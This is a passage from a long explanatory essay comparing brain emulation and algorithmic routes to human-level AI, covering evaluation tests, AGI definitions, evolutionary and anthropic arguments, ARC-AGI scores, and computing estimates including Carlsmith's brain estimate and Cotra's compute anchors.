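The sphinx's reviewers asked how its makers could have known the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it to be absurd. The makers could not have told by watching it walk. The simplest check is to replace the connectome with a shuffled or random one and retrain the rest of the system. If the behaviour persists, the connectome wasn't responsible for it. The fly brain model passed a version of this test for feeding. Eon has not published such a test for its virtual fly, and the game demonstrations would need one too.

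Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field now has its first standard benchmarks for predicting neural activity. But a purely statistical model could do well on them by learning which patterns tend to follow which. Interventions are a harder test for such a model. If researchers silence a neuron for the first time, a model with the right causes should change in the same way as the animal, while one that has only learned patterns of normal activity probably won't. The Ir94e result is persuasive because it involved an intervention and because the prediction came before the experiment.

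Claims about learning or about copying an individual need stronger tests. To test learning, researchers could give the model and the animal the same experiences for several days and compare what each does afterwards. To test whether a model copies an individual, they could record two flies, map both, and see whether each map predicts its own fly better than it predicts the other fly. No model has passed either test for a whole brain.

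The criteria for a minimal emulation require none of this. The fly brain model covers about 91 per cent of the neurons in the female fly's map, so it might qualify under the looser 90 per cent threshold, although it can't learn or get hungry. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fly could take three to eight years. Checking that forecast would require agreement on which tests count, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no standard criteria for judging an emulation as a whole. Eon is drafting its own framework, but it sells the idea of uploading and so has an interest in where the threshold falls.

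## What the algorithmic route requires

Researchers can compare an emulation with the brain it came from, but a designed or learned algorithm has no such original, and many very different programs might produce intelligence. This is why nobody has written a list of requirements for the algorithmic route like the one Sandberg and Bostrom wrote for emulation, and why they complained in 2008 that AI had no clear measure of how close it was to success.

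AI now has plenty of measures, but researchers don't agree on what counts as success. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. Sarma and colleagues also find that the best systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. These results show progress on particular tests, but a benchmark that systems have already topped can't show how far AI still has to go, so the 2008 complaint is only half out of date.

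### What evolution shows

The best-known argument that the algorithmic route can be completed works without a list of requirements. Chalmers gives it two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can probably do it too, before long. Unlike evolution, engineers have foresight and can aim at what they want. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made similar arguments since the 1970s, using flying animals as his comparison.

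Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have needed outside help, a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is the most serious of these, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why we might not notice it. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in $10^{1000}$, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so we can't tell which is true just from evolution's success on Earth.

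How much this objection matters depends on the disputed question of how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people, and you then learn that your room is among the first ten.

| Rule | Odds before you learn your room | Odds after |
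|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption: reason as if you were a random member of a class of observers | Even | 100 to 1 for heads |
| The same, plus the Self-Indication Assumption: your existence favours hypotheses with more observers | 100 to 1 for tails | Even |

The argument from evolution survives almost intact under the Self-Indication Assumption. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so our existence is strong evidence that it does. But this conclusion hardly depends on biology, which should make us suspicious. By the same rule, anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many people like themselves must become certain of it.

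The objection holds under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone if the reference class consists of evolved intelligent beings. Answering it then requires evidence that the selection effect can't explain. Steps that evolved more than once provide such evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that each step towards human intelligence happened once, among our ancestors. Octopuses evolved good memories and tool use separately from us, since our last common ancestor with them was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Getting from a very simple nervous system to a clever animal is therefore probably not extremely hard.

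This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, whose nervous system may itself have been a lucky development. Shulman's slides for MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, leave open three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step up from crows and octopuses is hard, or the common ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to extend. The absence of other species at our level doesn't show which is right, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following.

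Timing provides some further evidence. Suppose that intelligence required $n$ hard steps in sequence, each of which would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them within a time $t$ is then roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that do so as early as Earth did is

$$\left(\frac{t_e}{t_0}\right)^n,$$

where $t_e$ is the time that intelligence took and $t_0$ is the whole habitable period. If Earth has about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, this is $0.8^n$, or 80 per cent for one step, 21 per cent for seven and about 1 per cent for twenty. A long series of hard steps is therefore unlikely. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

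However, a small number of hard steps could still include one that is almost impossible. Hanson compared the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour, and supposed that we hear only about the successes. Judging from those successes, a lock that takes a million years on average would look no harder than one that takes ten hours. The physicist Brandon Carter also argued that if civilisations usually evolved much faster than ours did, it would be odd for the first one on Earth to appear so late in the planet's history.

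The argument from evolution still shows that human-level intelligence is possible, and it gives some evidence against particular ways in which achieving it could be hard. To show that engineers will find it easy, the argument needs a further premise about how good they are compared with evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that a sufficiently optimistic view of engineers would make the appeal to evolution unnecessary. They also consider rerunning evolution on computers, but doubt that anyone could reduce the computation enough to make this practical. And we can know that evolution found a solution without knowing what the solution contains.

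### Lists of components

One way to find out what the algorithmic route requires is to list the parts of a general intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book that learning, handling uncertainty and forming concepts would probably be central features of a human-level AI. This list is plausible but hard to use as a checklist, because present systems already do all three to some extent.

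Hendrycks and colleagues are much more specific. They take ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistics on how people's scores in different mental tests correlate. Each component is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
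| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues present the same two scores on the project's website, but give none for the stronger models of 2026. The table is therefore useful for understanding what the list measures, but it is a poor guide to current AI capabilities.

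The total can also mislead, because strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. A system that could store no long-term memories could still score 90 per cent. If every component is necessary, progress depends at least as much on the lowest score, which was zero for both models. But the lowest score is also a poor measure of how much progress remains, since one discovery about memory might raise it from 0 to 10 in a year.

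A more basic problem is that the list describes human abilities. Chalmers warned that abilities that go together in humans need not do so in machines, and the table supports this. It shows full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, which would be a very strange profile in a person. The detailed tests include keeping a musical beat and moving a mouse pointer quickly, but an intellect that exceeded people at science, strategy and persuasion seems unlikely to need either. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or muscles. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains that they exclude, out of sixteen in one version of the human taxonomy. Excluding them is reasonable, but other researchers could reasonably choose differently.

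The list is more useful as a description of the goal. A system that fails many of these tests hasn't reached it, but engineers don't necessarily have to build ten components to do so.

### Missing abilities

Other researchers start from what present systems can't do. The zero for storing memories corresponds to a widely discussed gap, continual learning. A language model learns during training, when a program adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model. It can draw on what is in its context window, the material it can take into account at once, but this doesn't change its weights. A brain model with fixed synapses has much the same defect.

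Software can save notes for the model and retrieve them later, as a person with amnesia might use a notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues try to test the underlying abilities separately, because a system can pass broad tests by compensating for what it lacks. Someone asking whether superintelligence is possible has less reason to object to compensation, as long as it works. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but they may work less well for skills, because reading notes on a thousand proofs doesn't make someone as good at proofs as working through them does. Whether a project lasting months requires learning skills through practice is an empirical question, and the answer matters more to this route than the score itself.

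Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack something more fundamental, a world model that predicts what will happen next and how actions would change it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system built around such a model, which could plan by trying out actions in the model first. LeCun doubts that text contains enough information about the physical world for a machine to learn this kind of model from it.

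He has also argued that a system which writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time will go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance $e$ of being a fatal mistake, an answer of $n$ tokens succeeds with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If fatal mistakes occur on average once per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never succeeds.

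The usual reply is that a mistake doesn't have to ruin the answer, because a system that can run its code or check its algebra may find the error and go back. If it repaired 99 per cent of its mistakes, the 10,000-token answer would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The formula is therefore a good argument only against systems that can't check their work.

Some evidence also suggests that a network can learn a world model from sequences alone. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predictions changed to match the new position. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, so this doesn't show that text is enough for learning about kitchens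 or laboratories. LeCun is very likely right that a superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, since it could hardly plan otherwise, but his case that engineers must design a separate part for this is less convincing.

### Learning in place of design

If learning can produce a world model, it might produce other abilities too, and the requirements would shrink to a general learning method, suitable data and enough computing power. Bostrom argued in 1998 that the human cortex works roughly this way. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks very similar across regions and species. Bostrom inferred that most of its specialised circuits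 come from experience, and that the whole brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. He noted exceptions, such as the hippocampus. People who lose it can't learn new facts, and no other region takes over.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into programs, but that general methods of search and learning that could use more computing did better in the long run.

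Training neural networks has also required less neuroscience than Bostrom expected. In 1998 the standard method was backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and he looked to the brain for better learning rules. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of connections. Faster computers, more data and improved network designs made a better learning rule unnecessary, at least for what AI has achieved so far.

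The short list understates the work, though, because somebody still has to decide what the system should learn from. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, one commenter argued that computing might be the easiest part of evolving an intelligence artificially, and that the harder part would be devising a series of problems that general intelligence solves better than specialised tricks do. The same difficulty arises in training, because a system improves at what its developers reward, and they can reward only what they can measure.

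The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 offer some support to both sides. The score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7, and it seems unlikely that anyone designed five separate modules for the five abilities it covers. The score for long-term storage stayed at 0 despite two more years of development. Long-term storage may need a different design, or developers may not yet have tried very hard to train it.

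### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models did very badly at first. When newer systems began to solve these puzzles, ARC Prize, which now runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles require solvers to combine several rules or apply them differently depending on the context.

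ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so players must explore to learn what their actions do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as the lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

The ARC-AGI-2 scores below are figures that developers reported themselves, collected by There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from tests that ARC Prize ran on games it doesn't publish.

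| Test | Date in 2025–26 | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | Developer's figure |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | Developer's figure |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | Developer's figure |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March | Best systems at release | Below 1% | ARC Prize's test |

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, so a score below 1 per cent showed that the best systems of March 2026 lacked something that people have, but not that only a new kind of AI could supply it. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people find easy and current systems find hard, so scores on a new test start low by design. Results at release can't show how long scores will stay low. On ARC-AGI-2, the developers' figures in the table rise from 54.2 to 85 per cent in less than five months.

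A high score doesn't prove general intelligence either. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, Chollet wrote on ARC Prize's blog that passing the test does not amount to achieving AGI. The ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles may be necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. A system trained on many similar puzzles might also score well without being much better at anything else.

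Passing many different tests is better evidence than passing one. Chollet suggested in the same post that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is sensible because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of tests, although people could fail to find such a task because they hadn't looked in the right place. It also only tests for human-level ability. To test for superintelligence, people need problems that they can't solve but whose answers they can check. Mathematics has many of these, but a plan for settling a war may take decades to judge.

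## How much computing each route needs

How much computing it takes to match a human brain depends on the route. Emulation needs enough to reproduce the brain's workings neuron by neuron, while the algorithmic route needs only enough to do what the brain does, by any method that works. The two amounts may differ enormously. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 1986 estimate by Thomas Landauer, based on memory experiments, that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime, or about 125 megabytes. By their own estimate, an emulation with simple spiking neurons would need 8,000 terabytes, about 60 million times as much, because the emulation has to store every connection whether or not anyone knows what that connection does.

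Engineers usually measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a machine does per second.

### Reproducing a brain at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed for most of the levels in their roadmap by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update one part and the number of updates per second. At level 5, for example, they assumed $10^{15}$ compartments, $10^3$ operations per update and $10^4$ updates per second, which gives $10^{22}$ FLOP/s.

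| Level | Parts to track | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | $10^{13}$ | 50 | $10^{15}$ |
| 4. Spiking neurons | $10^{15}$ | 8,000 | $10^{18}$ |
| 5. Ion channels and voltages | $10^{15}$ | 10,000 | $10^{22}$ |
| 6. Transmitters and metabolites | $10^{18}$ | $10^6$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 7. Proteins | $10^{19}$ | $10^7$ | $10^{26}$ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | $10^{20}$ | $10^8$ | $10^{27}$ |
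| 9. Locations of complexes | $10^{21}$ | $10^9$ | $10^{30}$ |
| 10. Single molecules | $10^{25}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ | $10^{43}$ |

Going from level 4 to level 5 increases the memory needed by a quarter and the processing needed by a factor of ten thousand. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that reaches $1.74 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, could meet the processing requirement for level 4. Level 6 would take nearly six million such machines. Most of the experts at the Oxford workshop expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6, a range over which the processing requirement grows by a factor of ten million.

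Sandberg and Bostrom called these estimates "quite debatable", and some of the arithmetic doesn't match the stated inputs. Their inputs for level 4 multiply to $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, ten times the total in their table. Zanichelli and colleagues also repeat storage estimates from the roadmap that go up to $1.12 \times 10^{28}$ bits. That figure comes from $10^{11}$ neurons with $10^4$ compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, which multiply to only $1.12 \times 10^{17}$ bits.

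An emulation would also need a simulated environment to see, hear and touch. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing one would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, which is tiny compared with what the brain emulation itself needs.

### A human brain on present-day chips

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out the cost of two models more carefully. The cheaper one treats each neuron as a single point. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with ion channels and lets synapses tire and recover over short periods. It leaves out long-term learning, neuromodulators and glia. Their published data put its cost at 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron and 80,000 per synapse. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, real-time emulation therefore needs

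$$(8.6 \times 10^{10})(3.45 \times 10^{6}) + (1.7 \times 10^{14})(8 \times 10^{4}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

and the synapses account for 98 per cent of it. This is about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure for level 5, largely because the roadmap divides each neuron into some 10,000 compartments.

Nvidia's H100 AI chip does $67 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s of ordinary arithmetic, so one emulation would occupy about 209,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues think a smaller cluster, such as xAI's Colossus, could handle a human brain, since its 100,000 H100s have a theoretical peak of over $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. But that peak depends on special circuits for multiplying dense grids of numbers, which suit AI models. A brain model's connections are sparse and irregular, so these circuits wouldn't help it much. With ordinary arithmetic, the same 100,000 chips reach $6.7 \times 10^{18}$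 FLOP/s, about half of what one emulation needs.

Even 209,000 chips would not be enough for a straightforward program, because the chips also have to move data. Such a program updates every synapse every tenth of a millisecond. If the state of each synapse takes up 16 bytes, the chips have to read

$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 16 \times 10^{4} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{19}\ \text{bytes per second}.$$

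An H100 can read about $3 \times 10^{12}$ bytes a second from its memory, so the reading alone would occupy nine million chips.

Nearly all of this work is unnecessary, because if neurons fire once a second on average, no signal arrives in 9,999 out of every 10,000 updates to a synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, using about 100 operations to calculate how far the synapse has recovered since the last signal.

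| H100s needed for | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating synapses only when signals arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 5,000 |
| Moving data | 9 million | 4,000 at best |
| Holding the data | 34,000 | 34,000 |

The figures in the last column are optimistic because signals arrive at scattered places in memory, and chips read scattered data several times more slowly than contiguous blocks. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the savings shrink when many neurons fire at once, and that neurons with detailed ion channels are hard to run this way. The calculation therefore still updates the neurons at every step.

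Event-driven programs don't reduce the memory needed, because the chips must still store idle synapses. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Long-term learning might double the total, since a synapse that changes over hours needs some record of its recent history. Storing most of the values less precisely would reduce the doubled total to about 3.5 petabytes, or about 40,000 chips. Going much lower requires deleting synapses. If the weakest half or more hardly matter, 1 to 2 petabytes might be enough, and the emulation would fit on 10,000 to 25,000 chips. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and some of the weak synapses may be recent memories.

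A reasonable range is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for each emulation. According to the computing forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, the world's AI chips would be equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Those chips could run 1,000 to 4,000 emulations if they did nothing else. The thousand copied researchers imagined earlier would need between a quarter and all of the world's AI chips, even at normal human speed.

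The emulation could run somewhat faster than real time at little extra cost, because most of the chips are there for their memory and have spare arithmetic capacity. On 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 22 microseconds to update them. Real time allows 100 microseconds per step, so the emulation could run at up to four or five times human speed, though the time spent on synapses and exchanging signals would lower that limit. Ten times human speed would allow only 10 microseconds per step, so the owner would have to buy more chips.

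In 1998, Bostrom expected processing speed to be the limit, not memory. Computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second, but a synapse that stores about a byte passes on 100 signals a second, so it needs far more speed for each byte. The ratio of memory to speed has since fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues report that NEC's Earth Simulator had about a quarter of a byte per FLOP/s in 2004, and that El Capitan has 0.003. They also report that processing power has grown threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory speed and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Over twenty years, these rates multiply processing power by 59,000, memory speed by 110 and the links by 29, a gap that engineers call the memory wall.

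### The largest simulations so far

Several teams have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain, or nearly as many.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-scale cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 0.9 trillion | 147,456 processors |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips |
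| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes |

The mouse cortex model has by far the fewest neurons in the table, but its neurons are much more detailed than those of the human-scale models. Researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. University of Electro-Communications (2025) reports 9 million neurons in 86 connected regions. An animation in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest, with each neuron's branches divided into many compartments through which ions flow.

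This model leaves out the rest of the brain, which contains most of a mouse's neurons. It has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, compared with over 4,000 in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that the MICrONS team mapped. The modellers took their cell types and connections from databases rather than a connectome. "It's a technical feat, but it's only the first step," said Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders. Yamazaki had also led the cerebellum simulation, which ran 578 times slower than real time but could reproduce a reflex that steadies the eyes.

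The human-scale models are cruder. The *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) used scans of living people to set the number of neurons in each three-millimetre cube and the likelihood that one cube would connect to another. It then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a brain scan. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the correlation was 0.75 across the cortex. The model's average neuron has about 560 synapses, compared with some 2,000 in the brain. Simulating one minute took between one and two hours.

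*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and most recent run, a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Feng and colleagues also used scans to decide how many neurons to put where and how often regions connect, but they drew the strengths and delays of the synapses at random. The model uses the simplest kind of spiking neuron, and its synapses never change. They left out learning because they think biologists don't yet know enough about its rules to set them for a whole brain.

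CerebroSim also illustrates the memory wall. The nodes it used have a combined peak of about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, but the simulation sustained $2.4 \times 10^{16}$, or 1.1 per cent. The mouse cortex simulation used less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's rated speed. A spiking network sends huge numbers of tiny messages, averaging 357 bytes in CerebroSim, through interconnects that work best with several thousand bytes at a time. The team partly reduced this problem by bundling messages that were going the same way and sending them early, which was possible because signals in a brain take time to arrive.

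Feng and colleagues also found a way to avoid storing synapses. Because a formula generates the random wiring, the program can recreate a neuron's synapses whenever it fires and then discard them. In a test on a small part of the model, their methods cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. This works only because the wiring is random and fixed. An emulation can't regenerate a particular person's synapses from a formula, and it has to store how they change.

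These runs are good evidence that computers can handle a network as large as the brain, though not one with the connections of any actual brain. An emulation of one person would need more memory for each synapse, and probably more arithmetic for each neuron.

### Matching what a brain does

Bostrom's 1998 paper gives an upper and a lower estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities. For the upper estimate, he multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to $10^{17}$ operations per second. He thought the true figure could be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so a computer might replace a thousand of them with something simpler.

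The lower estimate, $10^{14}$, comes from Hans Moravec. The retina detects edges, as do programs for robot vision. Moravec used the computing such a program needs as an estimate of the retina's useful work, then scaled it up to the size of the brain. Bostrom argued that the retina should, if anything, be more efficient than the rest of the brain, because evolution has had longer to optimise such a basic task. But the retina also detects motion and adjusts to changes in light, so a program that only finds edges may do only part of the retina's work.

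Estimates made by counting parts depend heavily on which parts one counts. Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate of $10^{23}$ FLOP/s that treats every protein molecule as a computing element, and another of $10^{28}$ that does the same for microtubules, the tiny tubes that give cells their shape. Both estimates apply only if the brain uses these molecules to compute, and nobody has shown that it does.

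In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compares four ways to make the estimate:

- Counting signals. Between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses every second. If each is worth 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain needs $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.
- Comparing functions. This generalises Moravec's method to other parts of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and to newer programs.
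- Energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second, which limits its computing if every operation erases at least one bit.
- Communication. One can ask how much information moves around the brain and what computers with similar traffic can do. Carlsmith found this method promising but undeveloped.

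He concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ is below 10 per cent. His central figure is 14,000 times lower than the one for detailed emulation, because a program that only has to match the brain's abilities does not have to simulate the ion channels or much of the redundancy.

Carlsmith's estimate assumes that somebody has the right software, and does not measure how hard that software is to find. The supercomputer Roadrunner passed $10^{15}$ FLOP/s in 2008, and a single H100, a chip on sale since 2022, reaches about that speed on the dense arithmetic that suits AI models. If Carlsmith is right, one H100 could in principle do the thinking of a person.

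### Compute anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to find the program. Developers now find their programs mostly by training, so she asked how much computation would be needed to train an AI that could transform the world. Her draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) gives estimates called compute anchors, each of which starts from a biological quantity.

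The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person becomes a capable adult in about $10^9$ seconds, or 32 years, so if the brain does $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, growing up takes

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The evolution anchor instead counts the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time, most of them no more intelligent than a tiny worm, and that each performed $10^4$ FLOP/s. Over a billion years, this comes to roughly $10^{41}$ FLOP.

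One can compare these numbers with real training runs. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight per token of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took $6 \times 1.75 \times 10^{11} \times 3 \times 10^{11} \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Developers rarely publish such details now, so the other figures for AI models in this table are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

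| Training run or anchor | FLOP |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, an image classifier, 2012 | $5 \times 10^{17}$ |
| GPT-3, 2020 | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Lifetime anchor | $10^{24}$ |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Grok 4, 2025 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ |

GPT-4 used about twenty times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, yet its low score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues shows that it was far from matching a capable adult. This refutes the simplest reading of the anchor, that a lifetime's worth of computation is enough whatever the method. With some methods $10^{24}$ FLOP may still be enough, since people manage with that much if Carlsmith's central figure is right. But if the brain needs $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4 used.

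People also learn under very different conditions from neural networks. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 220 million by the age of thirty, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 read. People learn much more from each word, perhaps because evolved genes give a newborn's brain some structure, while a network usually starts training with random weights. Cotra knew this and gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

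The evolution anchor, which she gave 10 per cent, errs on the high side because it assumes that engineers search for intelligence no more cleverly than natural selection did. Still, it isn't a strict upper limit. It leaves out the computing needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, and if human intelligence took an enormous amount of luck, a rerun of evolution might fail.

Most of the weight in Cotra's report, 65 per cent, went to three anchors between these extremes. They assume a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, and estimate the cost of training it as

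$$C = F \times H \times D,$$

where $F$ is the computation for each second of the network's experience, $D$ is the number of examples it needs, and $H$ is the "horizon", the number of seconds it has to act before it finds out how well it did. Someone who guesses the next word in a sentence finds out at once, but someone who runs a company may wait months. With $F = 10^{15}$ and $D = 10^{13}$, to take round numbers, a horizon of one second gives $10^{28}$ FLOP and a horizon of about a day, or $10^5$ seconds, gives $10^{33}$. The three anchors differ mainly in this horizon.

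The horizon is probably the most important unknown in the report, and biological data don't provide its value. Language models train mostly by predicting the next word, yet they acquire some ability to do much longer tasks. If that continues, the low end of the computing range is more relevant. But if models can learn to plan over months only by practicing it, training could take millions of times more computing.

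### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use electricity so differently. He argued that the same is true of computation. In his view, how much an AI needs depends on which algorithms its builders know, and a single discovery could change the amount by orders of magnitude, so nobody can estimate it from a brain, a childhood or the history of life.

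The record since Moravec's estimate gives this some support. Supercomputers reached his $10^{14}$ operations per second in the mid-2000s, but AI did not advance noticeably as a result, because nobody had a program that could use them to think. GPT-4 passed the lifetime anchor and was better than GPT-3, as one would expect from a larger model, but nothing suggests that $10^{24}$ FLOP was a threshold.

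The comparison with watts is too strong, though. Extra computation has improved neural networks regularly enough that Sarma and colleagues find it useful in forecasting, while extra electricity doesn't make a program smarter. But this evidence comes from AI models, so it supports forecasts based on computing in general more than it supports a figure derived from the brain.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky that the anchors are more useful as bounds than for picking a date. If brute-force training would work with some amount of computing, then a better algorithm can only make AI arrive before that much computing is available. This seems right, and it answers the complaint about unknown discoveries, because they would all make AI arrive sooner. But the bound depends on the assumption that brute force would work. It is also very loose, since the anchors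 span 17 orders of magnitude and the higher ones are far beyond any training run so far.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo suggested an approach that doesn't rely on biology. He imagined that researchers suddenly had a trillion times more computing power than in 2020 and listed projects they might try, such as training a vastly larger language model or trying to evolve intelligence in a simulated world. Readers then had to judge whether any of these would succeed. This lets people argue about particular projects, though the answer still depends on judgement, as does the choice of weights for the six anchors.

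By 2026, researchers had still done little to check such models systematically against events. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the assumptions of the influential ones, test how much the results depend on them, and compare predictions with outcomes, as people do with climate models. One assumption already looks wrong. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed every two or three years, which would make it about four times smaller after five years. At the yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues report, it would be 243 times smaller. Their rate applies to performance that AI has already reached, so the computing needed for abilities that no system has yet could fall more slowly.

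## Combining the requirements when rates of progress are unknown

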